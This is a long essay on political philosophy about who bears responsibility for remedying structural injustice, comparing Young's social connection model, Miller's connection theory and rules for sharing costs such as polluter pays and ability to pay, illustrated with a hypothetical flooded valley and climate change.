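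To show that people can share responsibility for a harm without participating in it, Gunnemyr uses an example of McKeown's. Parents in northern Thailand, Laos, Burma and Cambodia sell teenage girls to Thai brothels. The girls sign contracts that put them in debt for their purchase price plus interest, and they must work until the owner decides they have repaid it. Suppose some people who have no part in this could, with little sacrifice, make girls far less vulnerable to it, for instance by reducing demand and improving the prospects of poor families. Gunnemyr thinks they obviously share a responsibility to do so. Under Young's limiting principle, these outsiders have no such responsibility, but the brothel owners and customers do, and the owners and customers are the people least likely to act.

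He adds that many activists are outsiders. People who protest against fur farming do not usually buy fur, and those who campaign against the rhino horn trade presumably do not buy horn. It would be odd to tell them that they are wrong to think they have a responsibility.

McKeown's wide reading could bring these people back in, because anyone who takes part in the global economy would share responsibility for every unjust process within it. Gunnemyr finds this less appealing than Young's original view, since buying bread at the local supermarket would make someone responsible for opposing slavery in Thai brothels. He also thinks it fails, because people with no economic connection to an injustice can still seem to have a responsibility to address it. He imagines scientists, cut off from the global economy for years, who invent something that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories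 with little burden on anyone. He also imagines researchers who discover an injustice on a remote island and could help the islanders end it without overriding their wishes. His real-world example is Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. If a group abroad could have obstructed that regime without great sacrifice, the regime's isolation would hardly have been a reason not to.

Young's defenders can reply that outsiders have a different kind of duty. Young accepts that people owe some things to one another simply as human beings, though she thinks justice requires more. So the scientists may have to help for the same reason as the stranger at the pond, while the brands must help because they are part of the unjust scheme. This reply preserves Young's boundary and may explain why an outsider can stop helping sooner than a participant. But the social connection model then leaves out some of the people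 who must do something about the injustice, so identifying all of them requires another principle as well.

Gunnemyr also finds a tension inside the model. He argues that all four parameters reduce to capacity, even interest, because the workers' special contribution is their knowledge of the factories. He asks why capacity should be irrelevant to deciding who shares the duty if it matters most in deciding what those who share it should do. His argument works better for some parameters than for others. If privilege means how much an agent benefits, as McKeown puts it, it looks more like a separate reason for helping than a measure of ability.

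Marin's *Structural Responsibility* (2024) offers defenders of Young's model a possible answer. Marin holds that responsibility belongs to agents whom unjust structures have made what they are, because this gives them the power to transform those structures. For example, a brand can rewrite its contracts only because of its position as a brand. On this view participation and capacity usually go together, which would explain why Young relies on participation. The view does not help with the off-grid scientists, who have the capacity but hold no such position.

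### Participants who cannot act

Gunnemyr also argues that taking part is not enough to give someone the responsibility. Some brothel owners lock girls up and hurt them if they refuse to work. These girls take part in the process, but it would be perverse to say they have a duty to reform it. In less extreme cases, a garment worker who joins a union may be fired and see the family go hungry, and a single parent with several badly paid jobs has no time to campaign about clothing factories. Even comfortable people take part in more harmful processes than they could ever challenge.

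Young's first defence is that people may choose how to carry out this responsibility. Gunnemyr adds that they may also choose when. A parent must make sure that a child learns to swim, but may choose the pool and the year. A worker who has no chance to act now may have one later. However, some people will die before they get a chance to act, and the girls in the brothels need help now.

Young can also reply that her model does not blame the girls. But she does allow criticism of those who fail to act, and Gunnemyr asks what the point of criticism would be here. A teacher can reasonably tell a student to read a certain book and rewrite an essay, but not if the student cannot get the book. McKeown defends the distinction between criticism and blame in her interview with The Irish Times. She says that one can steer people in the right direction without judging their character, and that blame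 can overlook why someone is not acting. That seems true of the shopper, but criticism of an enslaved teenager is still misplaced.

The better defence is to amend the model. McKeown excuses people whose circumstances make them unable to act, and she exempts young children and people with severe mental illness because they do not meet the conditions of full agency. Gunnemyr accepts these excuses and exemptions but thinks they do not cover everyone. A garment worker might be able to join a union and survive the consequences, but then earn too little to support a family. This worker has a responsibility, but the duty to the family outweighs it. He therefore treats the responsibility as a pro tanto obligation, a weighty reason that other obligations can outweigh.

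With both changes, anyone who takes part in an unjust process has a pro tanto obligation to challenge it, unless they lack a reasonable opportunity to do so. This version of Young's claim is modest and plausible, and her defenders would lose little by accepting it. But it makes participation only a starting point for deciding who shares the duty. Gunnemyr goes further and suggests that the obligation comes from other facts that are usually true of participants, rather than from participation itself: they cause the injustice to continue, benefit from it, can change it, or belong to some community with its victims. He takes most of this list from Miller.

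### Powerful agents

McKeown agrees with Young that everyone connected to an injustice shares a political responsibility, but she thinks Young puts too little on the most powerful agents. In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, she traces the problem to the idea of reproduction. She accepts that people's actions keep structures going but denies that structures exist only in those actions. A landlord has the power to evict a tenant before the two have met, because property law, the courts and the police back that power. Landlords also have an interest in high rents, whatever their character. Saying only that landlord and tenant both reproduce the housing market leaves out these differences in power and interest.

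She therefore divides structural injustice into three types.

| Type | Outcome | Agents who could remedy it | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Unintended and unforeseeable | None; only wholesale change would work | Climate change, tentatively |
| Avoidable | Foreseeable | Some, but they fail to act | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Intended, because powerful agents benefit | Some, but they keep the injustice going | Sweatshops |

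Young presents Sandy's difficulty finding a flat as the result of many people acting within constraints. McKeown objects that governments and landlords could do a good deal about such cases, citing Matthew Desmond's study of eviction. In American housing courts, about 90% of landlords have lawyers, compared with about 10% of tenants. A South Bronx programme that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. This is only one programme, and preventing evictions does not create more cheap housing, but the result shows that somebody could have acted. Barry and Ferracioli similarly think that much of Sandy's trouble is due to politicians who chose not to invest in social housing or to stop investors from keeping properties empty.

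Young places retailers at the top of a system that nobody designed, but McKeown thinks multinational companies deliberately preserve it by lobbying, setting their own industry standards, adopting lax codes of conduct and manipulating consumers. She argues that an attempt to perpetuate an injustice can deserve blame even if it fails. This is her reply to the objection that no company controls the result because many other agents also affect it.

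So McKeown splits the group in two. Agents who deliberately maintain an injustice, or who could relieve it and do not, bear moral responsibility and may deserve blame. Ordinary people bear only the political responsibility that Young described. This makes it much harder for the brands to claim that they bear no more responsibility than the shoppers. The distinction also matters for the water company in the valley, because McKeown's definition of an avoidable injustice requires only that some agents be able to remedy it, not that they helped to cause it. If the company could hold back the winter rain and chooses not to, it may be morally responsible.

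McKeown's types do not cover every case. She suggests that climate change may be a pure injustice because ending it might require a different economic system. But climate change is foreseeable, so it does not meet her definition of a pure injustice. If no agent can remedy it, it is not an avoidable or deliberate injustice either. Bulgan and Gentile report other doubts. Rossella De Bernardi asks whether an injustice is still structural when particular agents intend it and could end it. Marin worries that McKeown relies too much on powerful agents to bring about change, when less powerful people acting together may also be needed.

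De Bernardi's question is partly about whether the word "structural" fits sweatshops, which may not matter to a campaigner. Marin's worry matters more in practice. McKeown describes trade unions as a way for weak agents to build power against strong ones, so her theory can include them. But a group that waits for its most powerful members to act may wait a long time, since they often benefit from things as they are.

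### Drawing the boundary too wide or too narrow

On the widest reading of connection, everyone who eats bread made from grain grown on the drained land shares responsibility for the flooded village. That could be several hundred thousand people. The claim may be true, but, as with the ten swimmers around the pond, it singles nobody out. It can also suit the landowners, who may welcome the idea that society as a whole is responsible for the flood.

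A boundary that is too narrow may look much fairer. If the group is only A to E, everyone in it took part and nobody outside it dug a ditch. But the landowners might then spend years raising money for a flood bank while the reservoir upstream stands half empty and the water company truthfully says that it is not part of the problem. Those who draw the boundary may also have reasons to leave someone out. For instance, the council that convenes the meeting might prefer not to discuss the houses it allowed on the flood plain.

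Two questions help to catch these mistakes. The first is whether each member's refusal to act would make a difference. For most bread-eaters it wouldn't, though it might for a supermarket that buys a third of the grain. The second is whether anyone outside the group could do more than the members, or do it more cheaply. The water company could, but it doesn't take part in the drainage, so any duty it has must have a different basis.

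## Linking agents to a remedy: Miller's connection theory

Miller's connection theory provides a basis for the water company's duty. Contributing to the flood can link an agent to the remedy, and so can being able to hold back the water. Miller's 2007 book lists six such links.

Miller can include the company because he starts with the people who need the remedy, not with what somebody did. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Miller says that where suffering could be relieved, we are "morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for relieving it. Blame comes in later, as one possible reason for choosing one agent over another.

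Miller's 2001 article opens with Iraqi civilians living under United Nations sanctions. The philosopher Joy Gordon (2010) told an Oxford seminar that typhoid in Iraq rose from 11 cases per 100,000 people in 1990 to 142 in 1994. Bombing had wrecked the water and sewage plants, and the sanctions kept out much of what Iraq needed to rebuild them. Gordon mainly blames the United States, which blocked imports such as water tankers, but adds that corruption in the Iraqi government made things worse. The two governments could have argued for years over their shares of the blame while people kept drinking unsafe water, but Miller would ask who must now make it safe.

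Starting with the remedy also means that a fairly weak link can be enough. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, reports Miller's view that the pressing need provides most of the justification for the duty. The link only has to explain why the duty falls on one agent rather than another.

Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, explains why something has to single out the agent who should act. Studies have found that a person who collapses in the street is more likely to be helped when one passer-by is present than when six are. Each bystander takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing serious is wrong, and if the victim dies, nobody in particular is responsible. They would all agree that somebody should help, but they need a police officer to give orders or a shared norm that identifies who should do it.

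### The six connections

The six connections often occur together, so it helps to look at each separately. Suppose water pours through a sluice gate and floods a cottage.

- Causal responsibility means having contributed to the harm, even by accident. A walker faints on the footbridge, falls against the lever and opens the gate.
- Moral responsibility means having contributed through some fault, such as recklessness or a broken promise. The keeper, whose job is to close the gate before a storm, leaves it open and goes to a party.
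- Outcome responsibility means having acted in a way that foreseeably contributed, with or without fault. A farmer clears a blocked ditch, as farmers there usually do, and any sensible person could see that more water would now reach the gate.
- Benefit means having gained from the harm. A builders' merchant in the next town, who had nothing to do with the gate, sells the cottage's owner new plaster.
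- Capacity means being able to provide the remedy. A water company has pumps that could dry out the cottage in a day.
- Community means belonging to the same valued group as the people harmed. Former villagers who live overseas have no money to send, but they still think of the cottage's owner as one of their own.

On Miller's view, the keeper has outcome responsibility as well as moral responsibility, because moral responsibility requires outcome responsibility. The kinds of responsibility are easier to tell apart in the other examples.

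Some of these links are weaker than they look. The merchant gained from the flood, but only by selling plaster at the ordinary price. Dzah describes a stronger case, in which a thief steals money that ends up in the bank account of a stranger, who did nothing wrong but has to give it back. Daniel Butt, a political theorist who defends the principle that beneficiaries should pay, claims only that benefiting from an injustice can create a duty to repair it.

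Community may connect more groups than Miller intended. He uses it mainly to explain why people owe more to members of their own nation. On Brooks's account of Miller's argument, a shared identity can support special duties if the relationship is valuable in itself, the duties are integral to it, and honouring them does not give outsiders less than they are due. Brooks replies that a religion can meet these conditions as well as a nation can, and suggests that a profession might too. A white supremacist group fails the first condition. If Brooks is right, the Catholic Church may have a special reason to help Catholics abroad, which a theory limited to nations would leave out.

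### Outcome responsibility

Outcome responsibility is the least familiar of the six connections, and it matters a great deal for harms like the flood. The walker only caused something, and the keeper did something wrong. The farmer made a choice with foreseeable results, and Miller thinks the farmer is partly answerable for those results, good or bad. This holds even if the farmer neither intended them nor thought of them, as long as a reasonable person would have foreseen them.

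According to Dzah, Miller wants people to have some control over the benefits and burdens they receive, and some protection from the side effects of other people's choices. In his climate lectures, Miller applies the same reasoning to groups. Someone who works hard in a team deserves a share of what it produces, and if the team damages an environment that others use, that person shares the burden too.

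Being outcome responsible for a loss does not always create a duty to compensate for it. A shop that sells better bread takes customers from the baker across the street. Its owner could foresee the baker's loss, but nobody would demand compensation. If the baker's family then went hungry, Miller's premise would apply and someone would have to help. The shop owner's part in their troubles would be one reason to ask him or her to help, though perhaps not a very strong one.

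A landowner's kind of responsibility can change even if the ditches do not. Suppose C dug them decades ago, when nobody knew that wetland held back floods. C is then only causally responsible for the flooding. If a sensible landowner would have asked a hydrologist first, C is outcome responsible. If C leaves the ditches open after the first flood, although closing them would cost little, C is probably at fault as well. Barry and Macdonald reach a similar result by extending liability to harms that people could have foreseen and easily avoided. But on their view an agent who could not have done so is not liable, whereas on Miller's view such an agent may still owe the remedy through another link.

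### Why no single connection is enough

A theory with only one connection would be easier to use, but each possible connection gives bad answers in some cases. Fault and past contribution both left gaps in the valley example, and Miller finds a similar gap with climate change. The polluter-pays principle seems sound for a factory that poisons a river. But most of the people responsible for emissions more than a generation or so ago have died, so their descendants would have to pay.

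Capacity looks more promising, because it always picks out someone who can help. However, agents' present capacity partly depends on their past choices. Miller notes that Switzerland built its armed forces only for national defence, so it can contribute little to peacekeeping abroad. If only capacity counted, countries that had invested in forces able to serve abroad would have to send them every time.

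Miller also argues that we have to weigh how effectively each agent could help against the burden of helping before we can say who has the greatest capacity. *Distributing responsibilities* gives the example, quoted and criticised in *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), of the strongest swimmer on a beach. This swimmer may also be fearful, so that a rescue would cause great distress, or may simply dislike the attention that follows one. If another swimmer is only slightly weaker and would suffer much less, it is not obvious that the strongest should go.

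*The Capacity to Aid* defends the simpler view that capacity is just the ability and opportunity to do the job. Suppose two people could rescue a child equally well, but one is in a swimsuit and the other is in work clothes that the water would ruin. They seem to have equally strong obligations. On this view, a rescuer's fear affects their capacity only if it makes the rescue more likely to fail. Dzah instead measures capacity by how burdensome helping would be, because he thinks we can judge effectiveness only after the event.

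The example of the clothes shows that a small cost matters little when a child's life is at stake, not that costs never matter. If one rescuer would probably lose a leg and the other would only get wet, few people would think their obligations equal. Dzah's definition has a different problem, since we can often estimate effectiveness in advance. The water company, for example, knows how much its reservoir holds. Whether we treat cost as part of capacity or as a separate factor is mostly a matter of wording, and somebody has to weigh it either way.

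### When the connections point to different agents

Miller's procedure for choosing among agents can be set out as four steps.

1. Ask whether people are in a condition that it would be unacceptable to leave them in, and whether anyone could remedy it.
2. Find the agents with any of the six connections to those people.
3. If only one agent has a connection, assign the remedy to that agent, even if the connection is weak.
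4. If several agents do, compare how strong each one's connections are in this particular case.

People will disagree about the fourth step. The weight of a connection depends on the situation, as shown by an example of Miller's that Stephanie Collins adapts in *Distributing States' Duties*. A mountaineer is injured and someone from the team must help him down. If the injury is serious, perhaps the strongest member should go, in case the injured man needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend may be the better choice. If a teammate caused the injury, that person might owe him the help as compensation.

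Connections can also add up. Suppose the teammate who caused the injury is also the mountaineer's sister and is very strong. Any one of these facts might not be enough to single her out, but together they make her the obvious choice. Her causal responsibility counts for less, though, if slippery rocks and worn shoes also caused the fall, and the family tie counts for less if the two have been estranged for years.

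The burden of helping matters more for some connections than for others. Collins thinks we may be able to ask more of people who are at fault than of people who merely happen to be able to help. For example, if the descent were dangerous, a careless teammate might still have to make it when a strong stranger could refuse.

Different agents can also be responsible for different parts of the same remedy. Collins imagines five teenagers who earn pocket money by moving furniture. One of them, Tim, chats instead of watching his feet, and a bookcase slides downstairs and breaks a child's foot. All five should immediately lift the bookcase as hard as they can, whoever stumbled. The medical bill can be settled later, and if Tim's carelessness is the only reason the group owes anything, Tim should pay it. The valley could divide its remedy in the same way. The water company might hold back the rainwater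 this winter because nobody else can do so in time, and then charge the landowners for it.

### Whether Miller ranks the connections

Commentators describe the weighing of the six connections differently. Dzah says they weigh equally, Brooks says none is weightier than another, and Collins says their importance varies with the context. These descriptions would produce different results. For example, if the connections were always equal, a landowner with two weak links to the flood would owe more than a reckless one with a single strong link.

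Miller's own words support Collins. Brooks reports that when Miller rules out an algorithm in his 2007 book, he adds that we must rely on our intuitions about the relative importance of different connections. If the connections were always equally important, counting them would be an algorithm, and there would be no differences in importance to judge. Brooks and Dzah are right that no connection always comes first, but Miller can still say that fault matters more than capacity in one case and less in another. His 2001 treatment of the swimmer fits this reading, since even capacity taken alone requires case-by-case weighing.

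### Culpable states that escape

Brooks objected in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* (2002) that Miller's theory could let a state cause deprivation abroad, be to blame for it, and still have no duty to remedy it. In the Iraqi case, weighing the connections might assign the remedy to a rich neighbouring state with spare water equipment, while the governments that did the damage contributed nothing. Brooks adds that no international mechanism makes the chosen state help or holds the guilty state accountable.

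Miller can reply that remedial responsibility is only one kind of responsibility. Making a neighbour responsible for restoring the water plants would not clear the governments that wrecked them or kept them from working, and the neighbour could have a claim against those governments for the cost.

This answers the first part of the objection better than the second. A claim for repayment is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and a state that expects to avoid repaying has less reason to be careful. But weak enforcement is a problem with international institutions, and it would affect the liability model just as badly.

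### Checking capacity first

In 2011 Brooks proposed fixing Miller's procedure by dividing it into two tiers. First we find the nations able to provide the remedy, and then we weigh the other connections among those nations only. In a passage that Dzah quotes, Brooks calls it "nonsensical" to weigh a nation's other connections when it cannot help anyway. Dzah adopts a similar procedure. He counts a state as having capacity if helping would not push it below a minimum level, which he sets roughly at being able to meet its own people's most basic needs.

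This avoids assigning a task to someone who cannot do it, but it strengthens Brooks's earlier worry. A state that has caused great harm and then ruined its own economy drops out at the first tier, before anyone considers its guilt. Dzah accepts this consequence. In his example, the state that inherits responsibility for an old injustice can no longer afford to repair it, so a group of capable states must do so even though they had no part in the injustice.

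The two-tier version also has trouble with agents who can do only part of the job. If none of the five landowners in the valley can pay for a flood bank alone, a strict test would remove them all. Dzah avoids this by letting states pool their resources, and the landowners could do the same. A simpler solution would be to use capacity as a limit on how much each agent owes. A landowner who could afford a tenth of the bank could then be assigned up to a tenth of the cost, and a bankrupt one would owe nothing for now. Greater capacity could still count for or against an agent at the second tier, as it does for the mountaineers.

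### Relying on intuition

If there is no formula, two honest people can weigh the same connections and reach opposite conclusions, and dishonest people can do so more easily. The landowners will stress the company's reservoir, while the company will point to the ditches. Miller accepts in his climate lectures that negotiators tend to choose the principles that suit their interests.

He replies that even self-serving appeals to principle rule out some proposals, usually including the ones that would suit the speaker best. No country can say "we do nothing, but everybody else does something" and expect others to find it fair. The list of connections limits self-serving arguments in a similar way. A landowner who argues that capacity should decide who is responsible has to accept responsibility when the landowner is the one with the money.

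Intuitions also respond to facts. In the mountaineers example, most people would change their minds in the same direction about who should go once they learned that the injury was serious. That is a good reason to trust case-by-case judgment in simple cases, but a weaker one in international politics. Miller admits in his human rights essay that nearness, cultural similarity, historical ties and special expertise can each favor a different state, and that following them would send some states into danger more often than others. He hopes that states will discuss the matter and agree on which of them should act.

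### Using other sources to cover a shortfall

An agent with a strong connection to a harm may no longer be there to remedy it, as when landowner A dies and leaves no estate. Collins discusses a larger version of this problem, in which a state owes compensation for a wrong committed 200 years ago and no living citizen took part. She thinks a state should divide the costs of its duty among its members according to the sources of that duty (her term for connections), but here the main source applies to none of them.

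Collins proposes covering the shortfall from the other sources. Suppose that Australia owes Aboriginal people $1 billion, and that the duty rests 50% on wrongdoing, 30% on the capacity to repair relations and 20% on benefit. If no living Australian committed the wrong, we set wrongdoing aside and rescale the rest, so that members bear 60% of the cost according to capacity and 40% according to benefit.

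The rescaling is justified only if capacity and benefit are strong enough on their own to justify asking for the whole $1 billion, and if enough citizens have the capacity or the benefits. Each source can also justify costs only up to a limit. If capacity and benefit together would justify $0.5 billion, the state may pass on no more than that to its citizens. Without these limits, the dead wrongdoers' share would fall on whoever was left.

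In support, Collins cites the philosopher Leif Wenar, who observes that nobody demands reparations from the United States for bombing Dresden or from Britain for burning the White House in 1814. Many people think such acts were unjust, but the potential claimants are not badly off today as a result. Wenar concludes that reparations are really about improving present relations. Collins doesn't go that far, but she thinks that when an unpaid historical debt still troubles us, something in the present usually adds to it.

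One objection is that the original duty remains unfulfilled, since it came from wrongdoing and the duty that replaces it comes from capacity. Collins concedes this, but she thinks it matters more that the victims receive the money, and that the new duty can still refer to their particular history. Someone who wants an admission of guilt more than a payment may find this unsatisfying.

The other objection is that outsiders may have stronger connections than the guilty state. Collins imagines Myanmar several generations after a brutal oppression of the Rohingya, its Muslim minority, when the oppressors are dead. Australia may then be richest, Bangladesh closest to the victims, and China the main beneficiary. She answers that we must specify the remedy before we compare connections. Australia might be best placed to provide general help, but only Myanmar can repair its relationship with the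 Rohingya.

In the valley, then, A's share does not pass automatically to B, C, D and E. The people asked to cover it must have their own reasons for doing so, such as profits from drained land or room in their reservoir, and those reasons must be strong enough to justify the extra cost.

Some of the burden may still fall to no one. In his essay on human rights, Miller accepts that there can be a "protection gap", where people have a legitimate claim to protection but everyone who could protect them may legitimately refuse because the burden is too great. He suggests asking rescuers to accept only the kinds of risk they already run, such as crossing roads or driving. A protection gap is hard to reconcile with the premise that we must always hold someone responsible for remediable suffering. The premise is easier to defend if "remediable" means remediable without unreasonable burden, but then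 it offers less protection to people whose rescue would be dangerous.

### Miller and Young on the clothing factories

Young and Miller have similar duties in mind but would probably distribute them differently among people in the clothing trade, including the Filipino home workers who sew for J.C. Penney's suppliers.

Miller would first ask whether the workers' condition is bad enough to require a remedy. A 13-year-old working 16 hours a day surely meets the test. An adult who earns the legal minimum wage but has no say over sudden overtime might not. Young would be concerned about both workers, because her definition of structural injustice covers the threat of domination as well as deprivation.

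Miller and Young would also start with different agents. In the human rights essay, Miller gives each state the primary responsibility for protecting its own citizens and turns to outsiders when the state cannot or will not do so. He would probably begin with the Philippine government, which has authority over the factories and belongs to the same national community as the workers. If it failed, J.C. Penney would be a strong candidate, because it profits from the clothes and can change its specifications. A single shopper would hardly stand out. For Young, participation gives the company, the shopper and the workers themselves a share in the responsibility. Miller's procedure treats the workers mainly as people owed a remedy, so it gives them no special part in deciding what that remedy should be.

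Miller and Young may disagree about shoppers more because of economics than because of moral theory. According to Iwaki (2021), Miller seems to deny that affluent people around the world contribute to and benefit from a system that causes poverty. Iwaki thinks critical economic studies show that they do, and that Miller's own theory therefore makes them responsible. If so, Miller's theory would cover Young's shoppers, though mostly through weak links.

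Miller's theory handles Gunnemyr's off-grid scientists better than Young's does, because it can include them on the basis of their capacity. It has less to offer once the worst deprivation is over. If the Philippine government enforced its labour laws and no worker was in desperate need, nobody would have a remedial duty in Miller's sense. Young would still want the company and its customers to change how the trade works, because one cancelled order could put the workers back in desperate need.

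## Setting the size of each share

Miller's list of connections explains why the villagers can turn to a landowner or the water company for help, but it does not determine how much each of them should pay the builder.

The longest-running argument about the size of shares is over climate change. In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities" and agreed that developed countries should take the lead, but they did not settle what should determine the differences. *Distributing the burdens of climate change* (Page 2008) compares several answers. Countries could pay according to how much they have emitted, how much they have gained from emissions, or how much they can afford. The choice affects what individual countries owe, although some writers thought it hardly mattered because rich countries would pay most in any case. India and Canada,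 for example, each emitted about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2002, so they would owe about the same under the first rule but very different amounts under the third.

To compare the rules, suppose the village needs a £2 million flood bank, leaving the water company aside for now. The landowners differ in three ways.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drained land | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
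| Share of the profits from draining | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Resources | £0.5m | £0.5m | £1m | £1m | £7m |
| Share of total resources | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

E drained the least but profited the most, because those 10 hectares lie beside the main road and now hold a garden centre.

### Contributor pays

Under the "polluter pays" rule, each agent pays in proportion to its contribution to the harm. For climate change, that usually means a country's share of all past emissions. Developed countries account for roughly 75% of human carbon dioxide emissions between 1750 and 2005. The best argument for the rule, which also underlies Miller's idea of outcome responsibility, is that people who keep the good results of their actions should also answer for the bad ones. The rule also gives would-be polluters a reason not to pollute.

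For much of that period, however, emitters could not have known they were doing harm. Miller suggests that the risk became common knowledge around 1985, while other writers prefer 1990, when the UN's climate panel issued its first report. In *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, Caney reports the philosopher Henry Shue's reply that paying for a harm is different from being punished for it, a distinction Barry and Macdonald also make. Caney adds that the payment looks unfair only if we ignore what the emitters gained from the same activity. Miller accepts the general point, holding that a factory owner who innocently pours waste into a river has to put the damage right if the waste later turns out to be harmful.

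Miller also suggests that early emissions may have done little harm by themselves. He estimates that emissions up to 1985 would have warmed the planet by no more than about 1°C if everyone had then stopped, and that most of the danger comes from adding later emissions to them. The political theorist Joseph Chan answered with an example. A fallen tree serves as a bridge across a ravine. One group has crossed it for years to trade, while another has used it only to get medical help. When the second group starts trading too, the trunk turns out to be too weak, and they need a new bridge. Chan thinks the first group should pay most of the cost. Miller agrees only if every crossing wore the trunk down a little. If it would have lasted indefinitely under the old traffic, he thinks the groups should share the cost, perhaps according to how much each will gain from the new bridge.

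The valley is more like Miller's version of the bridge, because the village stays dry until the landowners have drained 60 hectares. If A dug the first ditches, A can truthfully say that those ditches flooded nobody for years. The others can reply that A used up half of what the valley could safely lose. On this view, responsibility depends on who took more than a fair share. Each of the five could have drained almost 12 hectares without causing a flood. A exceeded that by 18 hectares and B, C and D by 8 each, while E stayed within it. If they divide the cost in proportion to their excess, A pays 43%, B, C and D pay 19% each, and E pays nothing. Oxfam used a similar method in a 2007 proposal for sharing climate costs, which counted only emissions above 2 tonnes per person per year. Miller doubts that anyone has a right to an equal share of one particular resource. He thinks people need enough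 of it, and some may need more than others.

It is harder to assign responsibility for emissions by people who have since died. Miller imagines that his grandfather stole a picture from your grandfather and that it still hangs in Miller's hall. He is not to blame for the theft, but he is responsible for failing to return the picture. He thinks nations can inherit responsibility in a similar way, because their members claim the benefits of what earlier generations built and so should accept the burdens that came with them. But he does not think early emitters wronged anyone as clearly as the grandfather did.

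Page also points out an odd result of holding nations responsible. If a country with high emissions conquered one that had emitted nothing, the conquered people would have to share responsibility for their conquerors' emissions. Holding descendants responsible because they benefit from past emissions applies a different rule. Hayward (2012) reports in *Climate Change and Ethics* that Caney thinks this abandons the principle of causal responsibility instead of amending it.

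In the valley, contributor pays also leaves part of the cost uncovered. Dividing the cost by area gives A a bill of £600,000, but A has only £500,000, so £100,000 would remain unpaid even if A gave up everything.

### Beneficiary pays

Under the second rule, agents pay in proportion to what they gained from the activity that caused the harm, whether or not they took part in it. A and B would pay £200,000 each, C and D £400,000 each, and E £800,000. Page argues that, in fairness, anyone who benefits from an activity should help manage its bad effects. The rule also solves the problem of the dead emitters, because it applies to whoever has the proceeds now.

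Daniel Butt's version is narrower because it depends on injustice. Suppose a wrong leaves one person better off and another worse off, though neither did anything. Butt thinks the first person cannot sincerely condemn the wrong while keeping its proceeds and leaving the victim to suffer. This explains why the stranger whose bank account received stolen money must give it back. But the landowners drained their land legally, so E's profits matter on Butt's view only if the flooding is an injustice, while on Page's view they matter either way.

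People often receive benefits they did not ask for and could not have refused. Someone born in a rich country did not choose its railways, and the engineers who built them did not intend to leave their descendants a debt. Page replies by appealing to what he calls fair reciprocity. We cannot repay benefactors who are dead, but we can treat others fairly with what they left us. He admits that this is only a partial answer. It works best for benefits that people could still share. If E's daughter inherits the garden centre, she did not choose how her father made his money, but she does choose what to do with this year's profits.

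Page also considers an objection based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Industrialisation changed who met whom and when they had children, so hardly anyone alive today would exist without it. It is therefore hard to say that industrialisation made them better off than they would otherwise have been. Following Parfit, Page suggests that being brought into a life worth living can be good for someone even if it cannot be better for them than the alternative. The same problem affects contributor pays, since the victims of climate change would not have existed without industrialisation either.

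Measuring the benefits can be just as contentious. Hayward describes an argument that past emissions helped produce modern medicine and better technology, which raised living standards in poor countries too. Shue replies that poor countries had to pay for most of these things and often went into debt to do so.

Caney's main objection is that benefiting is not enough to create a duty. He imagines an Indian peasant who has no electricity but gains something from another person's excessive use of it. She still has less than she is entitled to on any plausible view of justice, so it would be wrong to charge her. This objection seems decisive against using benefit alone, but it does not rule out counting benefits above some minimum standard of living, and E is well above any such minimum.

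### Ability to pay

The third rule is, in Shue's words, that "the parties who have the most resources should contribute the most". If each paid in proportion to their resources, A and B would pay £100,000 each, C and D £200,000 each, and E £1.4 million, so everyone would give up a fifth of what they have. Page, like Dzah, would count only the resources left after meeting basic needs.

The main advantage of the ability-to-pay rule is that it applies even when nobody caused the harm. Page imagines that climate change were entirely natural. Under the contributor-pays rule, nobody would then owe anything, and rich countries would be free to leave the victims without help. Ability to pay also avoids the need to reconstruct two centuries of emissions.

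The ability-to-pay rule ignores how the harm came about. Page imagines that a few rich countries caused climate change by refusing to use cleaner methods, while other countries became equally rich without emitting much. Under ability to pay, both groups would owe the same. A defender of the rule can accept this result or give the low emitters a discount, which would make shares depend partly on contribution again. Hayward adds that the rule can create bad incentives, because countries that grew rich through efficiency would have to subsidise polluters. He reports that writers on climate justice seldom propose it as the only rule, though it may be appropriate where other rules fail.

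Caney asks why the rule should apply to climate change alone. If the rich should pay more because losing money hurts them less, or because their paying more reduces inequality, the same reasoning applies to schools, hospitals and foreign aid. A rich country that already spends a lot on development might then owe less for the climate than an equally rich one that spends little. Similarly, if E already pays for the village's only doctor, E could reasonably ask the others to take that into account.

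### Equal sacrifice

Miller's main principle for cutting emissions differs from all of these rules. He first exempts societies where poverty is endemic, and allows them to emit more if they need to in order to escape it. He thinks all other societies should bear the same cost per person, measured as the economic growth they give up by choosing the cheapest way to cut emissions.

If countries bear equal costs, those that can cut emissions more cheaply have to cut more. A country that still burns a lot of coal can make large reductions cheaply, while one that has already invested in wind power would pay more for each further tonne it cuts. Miller thinks no society above the poverty line could complain about this arrangement, whereas people in rich countries might resist having to pay more just because their economies had done well.

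One reply is that the same sum matters less to someone who has more. Miller answers that the cuts are modest. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, put their cost at around 1% of output, when economists expected output in rich countries to rise by more than 200% by 2050. Miller also cites research suggesting that above a certain income, a country's average wealth has little to do with how happy its people feel. For countries just above the poverty line, he would consider a sliding scale.

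Another objection is that heavy emitters would get larger emission allowances than everyone else, as if rewarded for past misbehaviour. Miller replies that the aim is to stop dangerous warming, and that there is nothing wrong with unequal emissions once the total is safe. He does think recent emissions should count, because people knew the risk by then. He suggests either measuring each country's sacrifice from 1985 or 1990, or charging the heaviest recent emitters more for the damage warming has already caused.

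Equal sacrifice is less attractive in the valley because the cost is large, and the principle depends on everyone who pays being comfortable afterwards. Each landowner would pay £400,000, leaving A with £100,000 and E with £6.6 million. If A and B were exempt, C and D would each lose two-thirds of what they have.

### Mixed rules

Like Miller's connections, each of these rules fails in some cases when used alone, so most writers combine them. Page describes a mixed view that Caney published in 2005, which has four parts:

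- Nobody may exceed a fair quota of emissions.
- Anyone who does exceed it must compensate the people affected.
- The global rich must cover what the first two duties leave out, such as harm from natural changes in the climate or from the emissions of people now dead.
- The global rich must also discourage others from neglecting their duties.

Page complains that Caney gives no weights or order of priority for cases where contribution and ability conflict.

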